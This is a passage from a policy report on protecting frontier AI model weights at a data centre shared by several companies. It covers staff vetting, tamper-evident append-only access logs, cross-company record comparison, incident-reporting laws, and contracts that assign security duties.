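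Private vetting to a common standard is probably enough for a site aiming at SL3 if the two-person rules work. It probably won't stop the state agencies that SL4 is meant to guard against, because a well-prepared agent will have a clean credit report and good references. An SL4 site would probably need deeper government checks, but only for SenL-5 holders if escorts accompany everyone else. The example site might have a few dozen SenL-5 holders.

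Having a government clear the staff may not work abroad. A host government that clears them also influences who gets the jobs, which is dangerous if that government might try to steal the weights. The developer's own government could vet the custodians it sends, but it would have trouble investigating local guards without the host's help.

### Screening by nationality

Some governments and companies exclude people by citizenship. The Government of Canada (2025) requires citizenship for Top Secret posts, and G42 keeps Chinese nationals out of its data centres. The main argument for such rules is that a state can threaten a citizen's relatives at home or order the citizen to cooperate, and even a loyal employee may give in. A citizenship rule is also easier to apply than a judgement about each person's ties.

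But citizenship is a crude measure of those ties. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole missile-detection technology from a Californian company, was a citizen of both the US and China, according to the Department of Justice. A rule that admitted only US citizens would have let him in. Ding is a Chinese national, but according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no sign that he meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence suggested that he was building his own company, which someone of any nationality might do. Two prosecutions are too few to show how common either kind of insider is, and investigators may look harder at some groups than at others.

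Nationality rules can also be illegal. US law generally forbids employers from rejecting citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export control checks had discriminated against workers who were not citizens. Under a strict citizenship rule, AI companies would lose many of their researchers, and a site abroad could lose most of its guards.

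A better rule would start with where people work and what ties they have. An engineer in China has to obey Chinese law, whatever passport he holds, so a ban on remote access from certain countries addresses a real power those governments have over people working there. The assessor can ask everyone at the site the same questions about outside jobs, foreign payments, and relatives whom a government could threaten. Someone with a worrying answer might still be able to work with a lower level of access and an escort. Where export law restricts access by nationality, the developer should apply exactly that restriction and have a lawyer confirm it.

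## Keeping access logs that no single party can alter

Vetting and escorts will not stop every dishonest insider. When they fail, the developer has to work out what happened from the site's records. At a shared site, those records belong to several companies, some of which employ the suspects. The developer needs to know what each company records and have a way to tell whether anyone has changed a record since.

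### What to record, and who holds it

After a suspected theft at the example site, an investigator would want at least these records:

| Record | What it should contain | Who holds it by default | Who might want to alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors and cameras | Every badge scan, including refusals; the escort for each visit; video | Operator and guarding firm | Guards |
| Racks and server cases | Each opening; each device plugged in | Operator for racks; cloud provider for servers | Hardware engineers |
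| Management network and firmware | Logins, full commands, firmware changes | Cloud provider | Cloud administrators |
| Key releases | Machine, attestation, software version, approvers | Developer | Key custodians |
| Reads of the weights | Account, job, file and amount | Developer; cloud provider for storage | Researchers, storage administrators |
| Network outflow | Amount and destination, for every exit | Cloud provider or operator | Network engineers |
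| Repairs and disposal | Ticket, serial numbers in and out, proof of destruction | Repair firm and cloud provider | Technicians |

Administrators' commands matter as much as their logins. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue behind the SL5 draft, recommends using a separate machine to analyse the full text of these commands. A log that recorded only script names would not reveal a malicious script with a harmless name. Hardware can also be tracked, as Google does by recording the location and status of every hard drive in its data centres from the day it acquires the drive.

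Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper-evident logs of attestation checks, and for accounting of the data that leaves a weight enclave. But their draft does not yet include NIST's group of controls on audit logs, so a developer has to get the details from the full catalogue.

Each company will normally log what it needs for its own purposes. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, part of the US government's security rules for cloud services, requires providers to coordinate with others who need the records when choosing which events to log. At a shared site, the developer should be included in that coordination.

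### Why yearly audits and separate logs fall short

Traditional audits rely on snapshots, as Guo and Tomlinson point out, while the models, software and storage in an AI data centre change all the time. An assessor who spends one week a year at the example site is there for about 2% of the year, and a thief with a 100-gigabit link could copy the weights in less than three minutes.

Guo and Tomlinson want automatic, real-time logging wherever systems handle training data, and chain-of-custody records that show who held the data at every stage of its life. Weights need the same treatment. Each checkpoint and each copy should have a record from its creation to its destruction.

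They also warn that the scale and speed of these sites make logging very difficult. Storing everything that crosses a single 100-gigabit link would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, every day:

100,000,000,000 bits per second ÷ 8 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1,080,000,000,000,000 bytes

A large cluster has thousands of links, but counting the bytes that leave through each exit every second produces only a few megabytes of data a day. Those counts would still show 2 terabytes leaving in one night, so the site can log rare, important events in full and keep only totals for the rest.

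If each company keeps its own logs, even good ones may show events in the wrong order when combined. If the door system's clock runs three minutes fast, a technician who walked in just before a 160-second copy began would appear to have arrived after it ended. NIST's catalogue calls for timestamps in Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference clock, or with a known offset from it, and lets each organisation decide how precise the timestamps must be.

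Identities are also hard to match, because the operator may record the technician as a badge number, the cloud provider as a shared account and the repair firm as a name on a ticket. Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces NIST's controls, explains that it is often difficult to trace a person across company boundaries. Commonly, only the first system records who made a request, and later ones record just that it came from somebody authorised.

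The cloud provider may keep its login records for a year while the security firm overwrites its video after a month, which is too soon to help investigate an intrusion like Storm-0558's. A company may also refuse to share its logs. For example, a cloud provider that also serves the developer's competitors might refuse because its records could reveal when those competitors train their models.

NIST warns that administrators who are under audit can block the logging or change the records. Its remedies include storing logs on a separate machine, writing them to discs that nobody can overwrite, giving administrators read-only access and requiring two people to approve a deletion. These measures work well against one dishonest administrator, but they do much less if the cloud provider as a company wants to hide something, because it owns the separate machine and employs both approvers.

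### How an append-only log works

An append-only log accepts new entries, and any change to an old one becomes visible, even if the company running the log made it. The method depends on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, like the one that attestation uses to identify a program. The log works like this:

1. A party writes an entry, for example that someone opened a server, and signs it so that it cannot later deny having written it.
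2. The log keeper calculates the entry's hash.
3. The log keeper joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, is left.
4. It signs the root and sends it to witnesses, which are computers run by other organisations.
5. Each witness checks that the log still contains everything it contained last time, and adds its own signature.
6. The party gets a receipt, which proves that its entry is in the log.

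With eight entries, whose hashes are h1 to h8, the upper part of the tree looks like this, where H means "the hash of":

h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

Suppose entry 3 records the opening of a server. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log keeper supplies h4, h12 and h5678. Anyone with the entry can calculate h3, combine it with h4 to get h34, combine h34 with h12 to get h1234, and combine h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log.

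A proof for a log with eight entries needs three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with a million entries therefore needs a proof of about 20 hashes, which is about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

Suppose a cloud administrator edits entry 3 a week later. This changes h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and the root, so the root no longer matches the one the witnesses signed. The witnesses would also refuse to sign the new root. A witness that signed the log when it had four entries already has h1234. When the log reaches eight entries, the log keeper sends the witness h5678, and the witness checks that the two hashes combine to give the new root. The result won't match if someone has altered any of the first four entries.

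An entry gains this protection only when the witnesses sign a root that includes it. If they sign every hour, someone who controls the log has up to an hour to remove a new entry. The example site should have them sign every minute.

### Certificate Transparency and the need for witnesses

The web has used such logs for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, but a dishonest or hacked authority could issue one for somebody else's site. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public append-only logs of these certificates, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. Different organisations run the logs. One is IPng, whose *Certificate Transparency* lists a production log it started in July 2025.

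Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an internet standard, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues extend it to signed statements about products. They concentrate on software but say the design also suits hardware. For a replacement server tray, the manufacturer could register the serial number and firmware, and the cloud provider could register its inspection of the tray. The developer could check the receipts for both entries without contacting the log.

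Certificate Transparency has a weakness that its designers acknowledge. A dishonest log keeper can maintain two versions of the log and show them to different people. At the example site, it could show the developer a version in which nobody opened the server. Witnesses can prevent this if enough of them have to sign every root, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains. If *k* out of *n* witnesses must sign, two conflicting versions can both pass only if at least this many sign both:

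2*k* − *n*

If a log has five witnesses and each new version needs signatures from three of them, one dishonest witness who signs twice is enough to let the log's operator get two conflicting versions approved. Requiring four signatures raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed to three, but the log then stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

The developer should choose witnesses as carefully as it chooses the holders of a split key. Suppose the five witnesses are the developer, the cloud provider, and an auditor, an insurer and a university that have no business in the host country. The host government could then compel only the first two.

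Public witness services are still too new to rely on for this. transparency.dev, a project of Google's TrustFabric team, has placed 15 purpose-built devices with custodians. It also runs test witnesses in the cloud but was still preparing a production version in 2026. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users to expect bugs. The log software is easier to find, and one available design, Sigsum, has built-in witness signatures. The example site could use existing software but should pay its own witnesses and set standards for their reliability.

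### False and missing entries

An append-only log proves that nobody has changed an entry since it was added, but the entry may have been false from the start. When a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at Google while he was in China, the door system recorded him as present. An append-only log would have preserved that false record, just as it would preserve a forged attestation.

Birkholz and colleagues accept that transparency does not prevent dishonesty, but argue that it makes people accountable. If the repair firm signs a false statement that it shredded a drive, it cannot withdraw the statement when the drive turns up.

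The tree cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Missing entries are easier to spot if each source numbers its entries and sends one every minute, even when nothing has happened. If somebody unplugs a camera for five minutes, its log will then show a gap. The parties should agree beforehand how to respond to gaps. NIST's options include a backup logging system and a partial shutdown. At the example site, the key service could refuse new keys to any server whose management log has stopped sending entries, while models that are already running continue.

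### Comparing records from different companies

Falsifying one company's records is much easier than falsifying three companies' records so that they agree. NIST recommends comparing logs from different sources and checking computer logs against records of who was in the building.

Google gave an example of such a comparison in 2024. A rack door alarm combined with a signal that someone has opened a machine might count as a high-risk event. Google's systems can then immediately stop sensitive work, wipe the data and cut the rack off from the network. Google can do this quickly partly because it controls both sensors. At the example site, the operator has the rack alarm and the cloud provider has the server signal, so both companies must send these alerts to the shared log as they happen.

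Some comparisons require creating a new record. The developer could put its own camera and door sensors on the racks that hold the weights to get a second record of each time they are opened. Google similarly adds its own physical security measures to the operator's when it uses another company's data centre. It also makes staff request temporary access to its production systems for a specific reason. An investigator can compare each request with what the person then did.

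Most information about a server's condition comes from its management controller, and an intruder may control that too. The operator's power meters provide an independent check, since a server running a model draws much more power than an idle one.

These are the mismatches that the example site should look for first:

| Mismatch | Harmless explanation | Serious explanation | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
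| A key released with no matching job | The job crashed before it started | Someone is extracting the weights, perhaps with a forged attestation | The independent log keeper, with records from the developer and cloud provider |
| A server opened with no repair order | The technician opened the wrong one | Someone added a device or took a drive | Developer, with the operator's video and an outside hardware engineer |
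| A repair order but no visit to the hall | Someone postponed the repair | The ticket was cover for a remote login | Developer and operator |
| A drive removed but not destroyed | A clerical error | The drive has left the building | Developer and guarding firm |
| High power use with no job | A test after a repair | A hidden job is using the weights | Developer, with the operator's meter readings |
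| More data leaving than customers' answers explain | A backup or software update | The weights are leaving | Developer, while the network's owner limits the connection |

A company whose staff are under suspicion should supply its records and explain them, but it should not lead the investigation. If a key is released without a corresponding job, both the developer's key custodians and the cloud provider's administrators could be implicated, so neither company should lead that investigation. NIST's catalogue allows another authorised organisation to review logs when a company cannot do so itself.

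Suppose the key service sends a key to server 212 at 02:14, but the cloud provider's scheduler shows no job there. The key service should first stop sending keys to that server. The investigator then checks whether a job failed just before 02:14, what data left the site afterwards, and who was in the hall. If a job crashed at 02:13 and the data leaving the site was normal, the cause is probably harmless. If someone opened the server at 02:05 without a repair order, the site should isolate the server at once and treat the event as a possible theft.

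Most mismatches will be harmless, and too many alarms teach people to ignore them. If the example site releases 200 keys a day and 1% have no matching job because of ordinary faults, staff have two cases to check each day. If a second, unrelated mismatch also occurs by chance in 1% of cases, the two will coincide this often:

200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a day, or once every 50 days

Two mismatches coincide rarely enough for the site to isolate the server automatically when they do. A person should still check single mismatches the same day, because a careful thief may leave only one. The calculation holds only if the faults are independent, but a broken clock could cause several mismatches at once.

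### Trade secrets, staff privacy and a new target

The companies have good reasons to resist sharing their logs. The times and lengths of jobs show when a developer is training a model, and the cloud provider's records also cover other customers. The same objection would apply to a live feed like the one G42 plans for Washington.

Sharing hashes instead of log entries keeps much of the information private. The witnesses see only the root hash and the number of entries, and under Birkholz and colleagues' standard the log keeper can store entries it can't read. But someone could still work out a short entry from its hash alone. With 600 badges, 50 doors and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are only about 2.6 billion possible door records per day. An ordinary computer could hash them all within hours and find the one that matches. Each party should therefore add a long random number to each entry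 before hashing it, and keep that number secret.

To compare the entries, someone has to read at least part of each one. The log keeper should be a neutral custodian, a firm that has no other role at the site and shares no owner or important supplier with the parties. Each party would let the custodian read the time, the type of event, the machine and a code that stands for the person. The rest would stay encrypted until it was needed for an investigation. The custodian would report mismatches and otherwise tell the companies nothing about one another. It would also become the ninth party on the access map, so the developer should check it as thoroughly as the other eight.

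Staff also object to the logs, which show when each person arrives, where they go and how long they stay. Only a worker's employer should be able to match the worker's code in the logs to a name, unless an investigation requires others to do so. Employers should also agree not to use the logs to check on lateness or breaks.

To meet limits on retention, a party can delete an entry and its random number after a fixed period. This doesn't break the tree, which needs only the entry's hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the person. A lawyer should confirm that this satisfies local privacy law. Two years would be a reasonable period for door and computer records, because some supplier breaches went undetected for more than a year. Video is bulkier and more intrusive, so 90 days might be enough. Earlier deletion should need approval from two companies, and all deletion should stop during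 an investigation.

The logs would also help a thief, since they show which servers hold the weights and when the halls are empty. To avoid giving intruders another way in, as SolarWinds' Orion did, the custodian should have no accounts on those servers and should receive entries through a data diode. The custodian should keep an encrypted copy of every full entry in case an intruder wipes the originals. If decrypting that copy takes any two of the developer, the cloud provider and the custodian, none of them can read it alone or block an investigation by refusing to help.

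## Deciding who is responsible, in law and in contract

Logs can show which company let a technician work alone, but the law and the company's contracts determine whether it owes anyone an explanation or a payment. Legislators have written one set of rules for AI developers and another for companies that run infrastructure, but several of the parties at a typical site fall under neither.

### AI laws and the developer

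California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025).

California's SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, but it makes the developer's own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose the framework promises that only vetted people can reach the servers, and a guard at the example site admits an unvetted technician. The state's attorney general could sue the developer under SB 53, but not the guarding firm. Before publishing a promise about security, a developer should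 check that its contracts oblige the other companies to keep it.

SB 53 does not define "unreleased". If customers can use a model over the internet but its weights are still secret, the sensible reading is that the weights are unreleased, though a company could argue that putting the model on the market released them.

The duty to report a theft under SB 53 is narrow. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their removal, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident, can also count. If someone copied the weights and nobody was harmed, the developer would have nothing to report. It might have to report months later if the thief used the model in an attack that injured people. It would then have 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if there was an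 imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The whistleblower part of the same law has a wider definition that includes damage to or loss of property. But its main protections restrict what the developer may do to employees who manage these risks. A guard or a cloud administrator who noticed a theft would probably have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same injury condition as SB 53 but gives developers less time to report an incident, 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the insurance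 publisher IRMI. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The RAISE Act also requires large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). The list would include a foreign fund that owns 5% of the developer, but not one that owns 35% of the building where the developer keeps its weights.

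If an operator's carelessness led to an incident, New York's law would let the developer argue to state officials that someone else was responsible, according to IRMI. The law gives private companies no right to sue, so a developer seeking money from the operator would need a contract or some other law. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. All three states let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

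The EU's AI Act goes further because it also covers physical infrastructure. Developers of the most capable models can comply by following a code of practice. According to the security association ASIS International, the code requires adequate protection for both the models and the infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists protection of unreleased weights and defence against insiders among the code's security measures. The duty to protect a model's weights lasts until the developer publishes them for download or securely deletes them, which avoids SB 53's ambiguity. A developer that rents its servers cannot protect the infrastructure alone, so it must get much of that protection by contract.

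The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to report to the EU's AI Office their security goal, the measures they have taken, and how closely these follow guidance such as RAND's. Developers must also assign responsibility for risks at every level of their own organisation, from the board to operational teams. The code does not assign responsibility to the landlord or the cloud provider. Yet a developer reporting a serious incident must describe the chain of events and the root cause, and at the example site it would need the operator's badge records and the cloud provider's management logs.

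Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The removal of weights counts as such a breach even if no one is injured. The code is optional, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show compliance with the AI Act in another way. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

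### Infrastructure laws and the companies that run the site

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers data centre, cloud and managed service providers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) specifies which incidents they have to report. For a data centre, these include a loss of data confidentiality, according to Global Relay's *NIS2 is here*. A compromise of physical access to the building also counts. An operator in the EU might therefore have to report an intruder in the server hall within 24 hours, while a developer in California could have no duty to report the loss of its whole model.

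Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but that status created no legal duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the centre only for itself. Many of the bill's duties depend on further regulations, so anyone with a site in Britain has to check which duties are in force.

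Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers data centres mainly when they serve governments or hold important data for other critical industries. A site used only by an AI developer might not qualify. The act sets a 12-hour reporting deadline for incidents that seriously disrupt an essential service. Secretly copying the weights would not disrupt the service, so it would more likely fall under the 72-hour deadline, which covers breaches of confidentiality.

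The US still has no general incident-reporting rule in force. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on November 10 that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA. The White House had been reviewing a rule for critical infrastructure companies since October 1, a year after Congress's deadline for finishing it. Many comments on the 2024 proposal had asked for a narrower scope. Meanwhile, companies can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from public disclosure. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*, described a separate pending rule for contractors that hold sensitive government information. A private developer's weights would not usually count.

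These are the deadlines for telling a government:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that follow it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | In force; optional |
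| EU NIS2 | Data centre, cloud and managed service providers | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller notice; a month for a final report | Applies through national laws |
| UK bill | Larger data centres and managed service providers | 24 hours for a first notice; 72 hours for a full one | Introduced November 2025; many duties need further regulations |
| Australia's infrastructure act | Company responsible for a covered data centre | 12 hours for serious disruption; 72 hours for other incidents | In force |
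| US critical infrastructure rule | Covered companies | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | At the White House on November 10, 2026 |
| US contractor rule | Contractors with sensitive government information | 72 hours | Pending in October 2026 |

Five of the eight parties at the example site would probably have no duty under any of these rules: the two funds, the builder, the guarding firm and the repair firm. Australia requires investors with 10% or more of a covered site to register their stake, but not to report break-ins. NIS2 mostly exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees, but it might cover the repair firm if the firm were larger and managed systems for its clients. Otherwise, the repair firm, which has the lowest security rating at the site, would not have to tell any government if it discovered that someone had hacked a technician's laptop.

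The deadlines are also mostly for notifying governments. NIS2 requires customers to be notified in some cases, and the UK bill would too, but a developer that relies on these notices may hear about a break-in only after the operator has decided it was serious enough to report. The developer therefore needs its own right to prompt notice.

### How power companies share a plant

Electricity companies have owned plants jointly for decades, and US regulators have worked out how to assign their duties. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the power grid, and fines for breaking them can exceed $1 million a day. Co-owners can have one company register on behalf of the others and accept all their duties for a particular function. Or they can register together and submit a written agreement that assigns each requirement to one of them. NERC intends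 its registration rules to leave no gaps or needless duplication.

NERC's standard CIP-004 covers people who can enter important sites or use their control systems. The power company must confirm each person's identity, including that of contractors' staff, check their criminal record for the past seven years, and repeat the criminal record check at least every seven years. When someone is dismissed or resigns, the company must remove their unescorted access and remote access within 24 hours.

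Another standard, CIP-013, requires power companies to have a plan for managing risks from suppliers. When a company buys equipment or services for its most important systems, the plan must cover how suppliers will disclose incidents and weaknesses, and how they will say which of their staff no longer need access. But the standard does not cover the contract terms or whether the supplier keeps to them, so a power company could ask for notice within a day, fail to get it, and still comply. The duties stay with the power company because NERC does not regulate the supplier.

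Nuclear plants have a simpler arrangement, with one company responsible for running the reactors. Four utilities own the Vogtle plant in Georgia, with shares of 45.7%, 30%, 22.7% and 1.6%. They have licences to possess their shares, but only Southern Nuclear, a sister company of the largest owner, has a licence to run the reactors. If a contractor checks a worker's background, the licensed company still decides whether to grant unescorted access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve in advance any transfer of control over a licence, including one that results from the sale of a parent company.

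Much of this would work at an AI site. The owners could choose one company to control access, assign every other duty in writing, and require consent before a sale. A 24-hour deadline for removing access is also practical, and a site with a single access list can remove it faster.

The biggest difference is that a regulator backs the power companies' agreements and can fine an operator or shut down a reactor. No agency licenses companies to hold frontier weights, so the parties have to enforce their agreement themselves. The incentives also differ. An accident at Vogtle would hurt the operator and the owners directly, but at an AI site the most valuable asset belongs to a tenant, so the operator would lose much less from a theft and might even commit it. A nuclear operator has little reason to steal fuel it already controls. An AI developer should therefore not copy the nuclear arrangement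 completely, and should keep control of the encryption keys whoever runs the building.

### One accountable party for each control

The contract needs a responsibility table that names one accountable party for each security control. That party must answer for the result even if others do part of the work, and a different party checks it. If the table names two accountable parties for the management network, each can assume that the other has disconnected a technician's laptop.

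Someone also has to be able to enforce the table. In many legal systems, a company generally cannot enforce a contract it has not signed unless that contract gives it rights. The developer at the example site has a contract with the cloud provider, but probably none with the repair firm or the guards. Separate contracts between every pair of parties would take 28 agreements:

8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28

A single security agreement that all eight sign would be simpler. It would take priority over the lease and the service contracts on security matters. Any company that joined the site later would have to sign it before its staff received badges.

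Here are five rows of the table for the example site:

| Control | Accountable party | Who else does part of the work | Who checks | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site access list | Operator | Every employer confirms its staff each morning; guards run the doors | Developer | Unconfirmed staff cannot enter |
| Management network | Cloud provider | Repair firm, during supervised repairs | Outside assessor | Affected servers receive no keys |
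| Release of encryption keys | Developer | Outside firms that hold shares of the key | Independent custodian of the logs | Releases stop until the custodian has compared the records |
| Destruction of old drives | Cloud provider | Guards check everything that leaves | Developer | No equipment leaves the building |
| Notice of a share sale | Infrastructure fund | State fund and builder disclose their own plans | Developer's lawyers, using company registers | Developer may remove its weights and end the lease |

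The agreement makes the infrastructure fund, as the largest shareholder, responsible for announcing a sale, because the joint venture has no staff to do it. The other two members still have to disclose their plans to the fund, because it cannot announce a sale it does not know about.

The operator is accountable for the access list because it runs the door system, but the developer can veto anyone who could reach its servers. Using this veto does not make the developer accountable for the list. If a guard admits someone the developer rejected, the operator is accountable for the failure.

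### Terms that make the table work

Flow-down means each supplier must impose the same security duties on its own suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues combine it with a list of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, continuous checks on them, and a register of approved bidders. A flow-down clause can still fail, because a three-person repair company may sign 40 pages of security terms it cannot meet. It is better to give such a company a short list of duties that match its access, and to reduce that access where possible.

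Flow-down can also slow notices down. Suppose a staffing agency supplies the technician to the repair firm, which works for the cloud provider, which serves the developer. If each contract allows 72 hours to pass on news of a breach, the developer might hear only after:

3 × 72 = 216 hours, or nine days

A thief using the whole of a 32-megabit connection would have finished copying the weights more than three days earlier. If every firm instead had to call the developer directly within four hours of suspecting a breach, a thief who started at the moment of suspicion would have copied only about 3% of the weights by the time of the call. The four hours should run from suspicion because a supplier can spend weeks confirming what happened. Notion, for example, waited 27 days for Fireworks' first notice.

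The right to audit a supplier should cover its subcontractors and not be limited to one visit a year. When the developer suspects a theft, it needs to be able to demand specific records within hours and require every party to preserve its evidence. Outside audits can test the controls at other times.

The developer should also be able to suspend a person, a company or a connection without first proving that anyone did wrong. The usual obstacle is the cost of stopping work. Stopping a site the size of Abilene for a day would waste about $22 million of the chips' value, assuming they lose value at the same rate as during a construction delay. A manager who might have to pay for that will hesitate. The agreement should therefore permit suspensions made in good faith and charge the cost to whichever party's failure caused them. If no party failed, they could split the cost by a formula agreed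 beforehand.

Security duties must also survive a sale. If an investor buys shares in the operator, it remains the same company, so its contracts normally continue, though new managers may interpret them differently. If someone buys the building instead, promises made by the previous owner may not bind the new one unless it accepts them. The agreement should forbid either kind of sale unless the buyer signs first. Lenders should sign as well, so that a bank taking over the site after a default must keep the same terms. Duties to preserve logs, keep secrets and help investigators should continue for several years after a company leaves.

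### Why a payment cannot replace a stolen model

Commercial contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay after a failure, commonly at about a year's fees. Suppose, using invented figures, that the repair firm earns $2 million a year at the example site and the model is worth $1 billion to its developer. A cap of one year's fees would limit the firm's payment to 0.2% of the loss.

The cap also weakens the firm's reasons to prevent a theft. If it has an 8% chance of letting the weights leak in a given year, and each leak costs the developer the full value of the model, the expected losses are:

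Developer: 0.08 × $1,000,000,000 = $80,000,000 a year

Repair firm: 0.08 × $2,000,000 = $160,000 a year

A safeguard that cost $500,000 a year and halved the risk would save the developer $40 million in expected losses. It would save the repair firm only $80,000, so the firm would have no financial reason to pay for it. Raising the cap on the firm's liability to $1 billion would change little, because a small company would go bankrupt long before it paid that much. The developer would do better to pay for the safeguard itself.

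Even if the developer were paid in full for its loss, the thief would still have the model. A court can order a company to return a stolen chip, but it cannot ensure that every copy of a file is deleted. Trade secret law may let a developer sue the thief, though a foreign state would probably claim immunity. The theft may also harm competitors and the public in ways that no contract between the site's companies covers. To collect anything from a supplier, the developer would first have to prove that the copy left through that supplier.

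The most useful payments are therefore for failures that happen before a theft and are easy to prove. The contract could fix a sum for each day that a former employee's badge keeps working, or for each drive without a destruction record. CFIUS's fine against T-Mobile worked similarly. The sums should be reasonable, because courts in many countries will not enforce one that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. The contract should also let the developer replace a supplier that fails repeatedly.

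Liability caps are still useful because, without one, a well-run maintenance company might refuse the work, leaving only firms with nothing to lose. A reasonable compromise is a higher cap for security failures and no cap for deliberate theft or concealment. The developer should not expect to recover the value of the model under any of these terms.

Insurance has similar limits. Cyber policies usually pay for investigations, legal claims and lost business, but many exclude the value of stolen intellectual property. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has also required standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks, the kind SL4 is meant to stop. Before relying on a policy, the developer should ask the insurer in writing whether it would pay if a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights without damaging anything.

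Congress helped the nuclear industry settle who pays for an accident. As of 2024, each US reactor site had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceeded that amount, every reactor operator would contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total cover to roughly $16 billion. A comparable fund for AI sites could compensate people harmed with a stolen model, but it couldn't recover the model.

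### Three ways to divide responsibility

The parties could make the developer responsible for everything. It has the most to lose, it knows which files matter, and AI laws already hold it to its promises. One company would then write the rules and answer for them. But the developer cannot dismiss a guard or open the landlord's door system, so it would answer for people it does not control. An operator hosting several developers might also receive conflicting instructions. This arrangement works best when the developer rents the whole building and chooses its contractors.

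A lead operator could take charge instead, as at a nuclear plant. It is on site at all hours, already manages the doors and the contractors, and could remove an intruder without first consulting the other parties. The law firm Wiley observes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that Guo and Tomlinson describe security as a shared responsibility but put more emphasis on what operators should do. Wiley adds that contracts may eventually incorporate the guidance, as they have other NIST publications. However, the developer may have to guard against the lead operator itself. At the example site, the operator earns a yearly fee, is rated SL2, and was appointed by shareholders that include a foreign state. Giving it every duty would concentrate the risk in a company that has no stake in the model.

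Dividing duties by control, as power companies that register together do, gives each duty to the company with the access and skills to carry it out. It can also prevent any one company from stealing the weights alone. This arrangement tends to fail where two companies' duties meet. For example, a repair firm may bring its own laptop through the operator's door and connect it to the cloud provider's network. All three companies can do what their contracts require while nobody checks the laptop. After a theft, they may spend months arguing about whose duty it was to check it.

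The example site should divide its duties and name a default party for anything the table leaves out. The cloud provider is the best choice because it has a higher security rating than the operator, works in the server halls, and already has contracts with both the developer and the repair firm. But it is also one of the parties best placed to steal the weights, so the developer should keep control of the keys and the right to suspend access. If someone finds that no company is checking the technicians' laptops, for example, the cloud provider has to start checking them the same day, and the parties can settle who pays later.

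## Testing the arrangement and responding to a suspected theft

A contract can oblige the cloud provider to check technicians' laptops, but somebody still has to find out whether the provider does so. The simplest way is to send in a technician with an unapproved laptop on an ordinary working day and see whether anyone stops her. The dated result is better evidence than a certificate, because it shows whether a control that a thief would have to get past worked that day.

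### What existing reports leave out

Suppliers usually offer a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers only the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, so it is much stronger evidence. A company can exclude its subcontractors from either type, so a report on the cloud provider might leave out the operator's doors and the repair firm. An ISO 27001 certificate covers only the places and activities named in its scope, which may not include the server hall.

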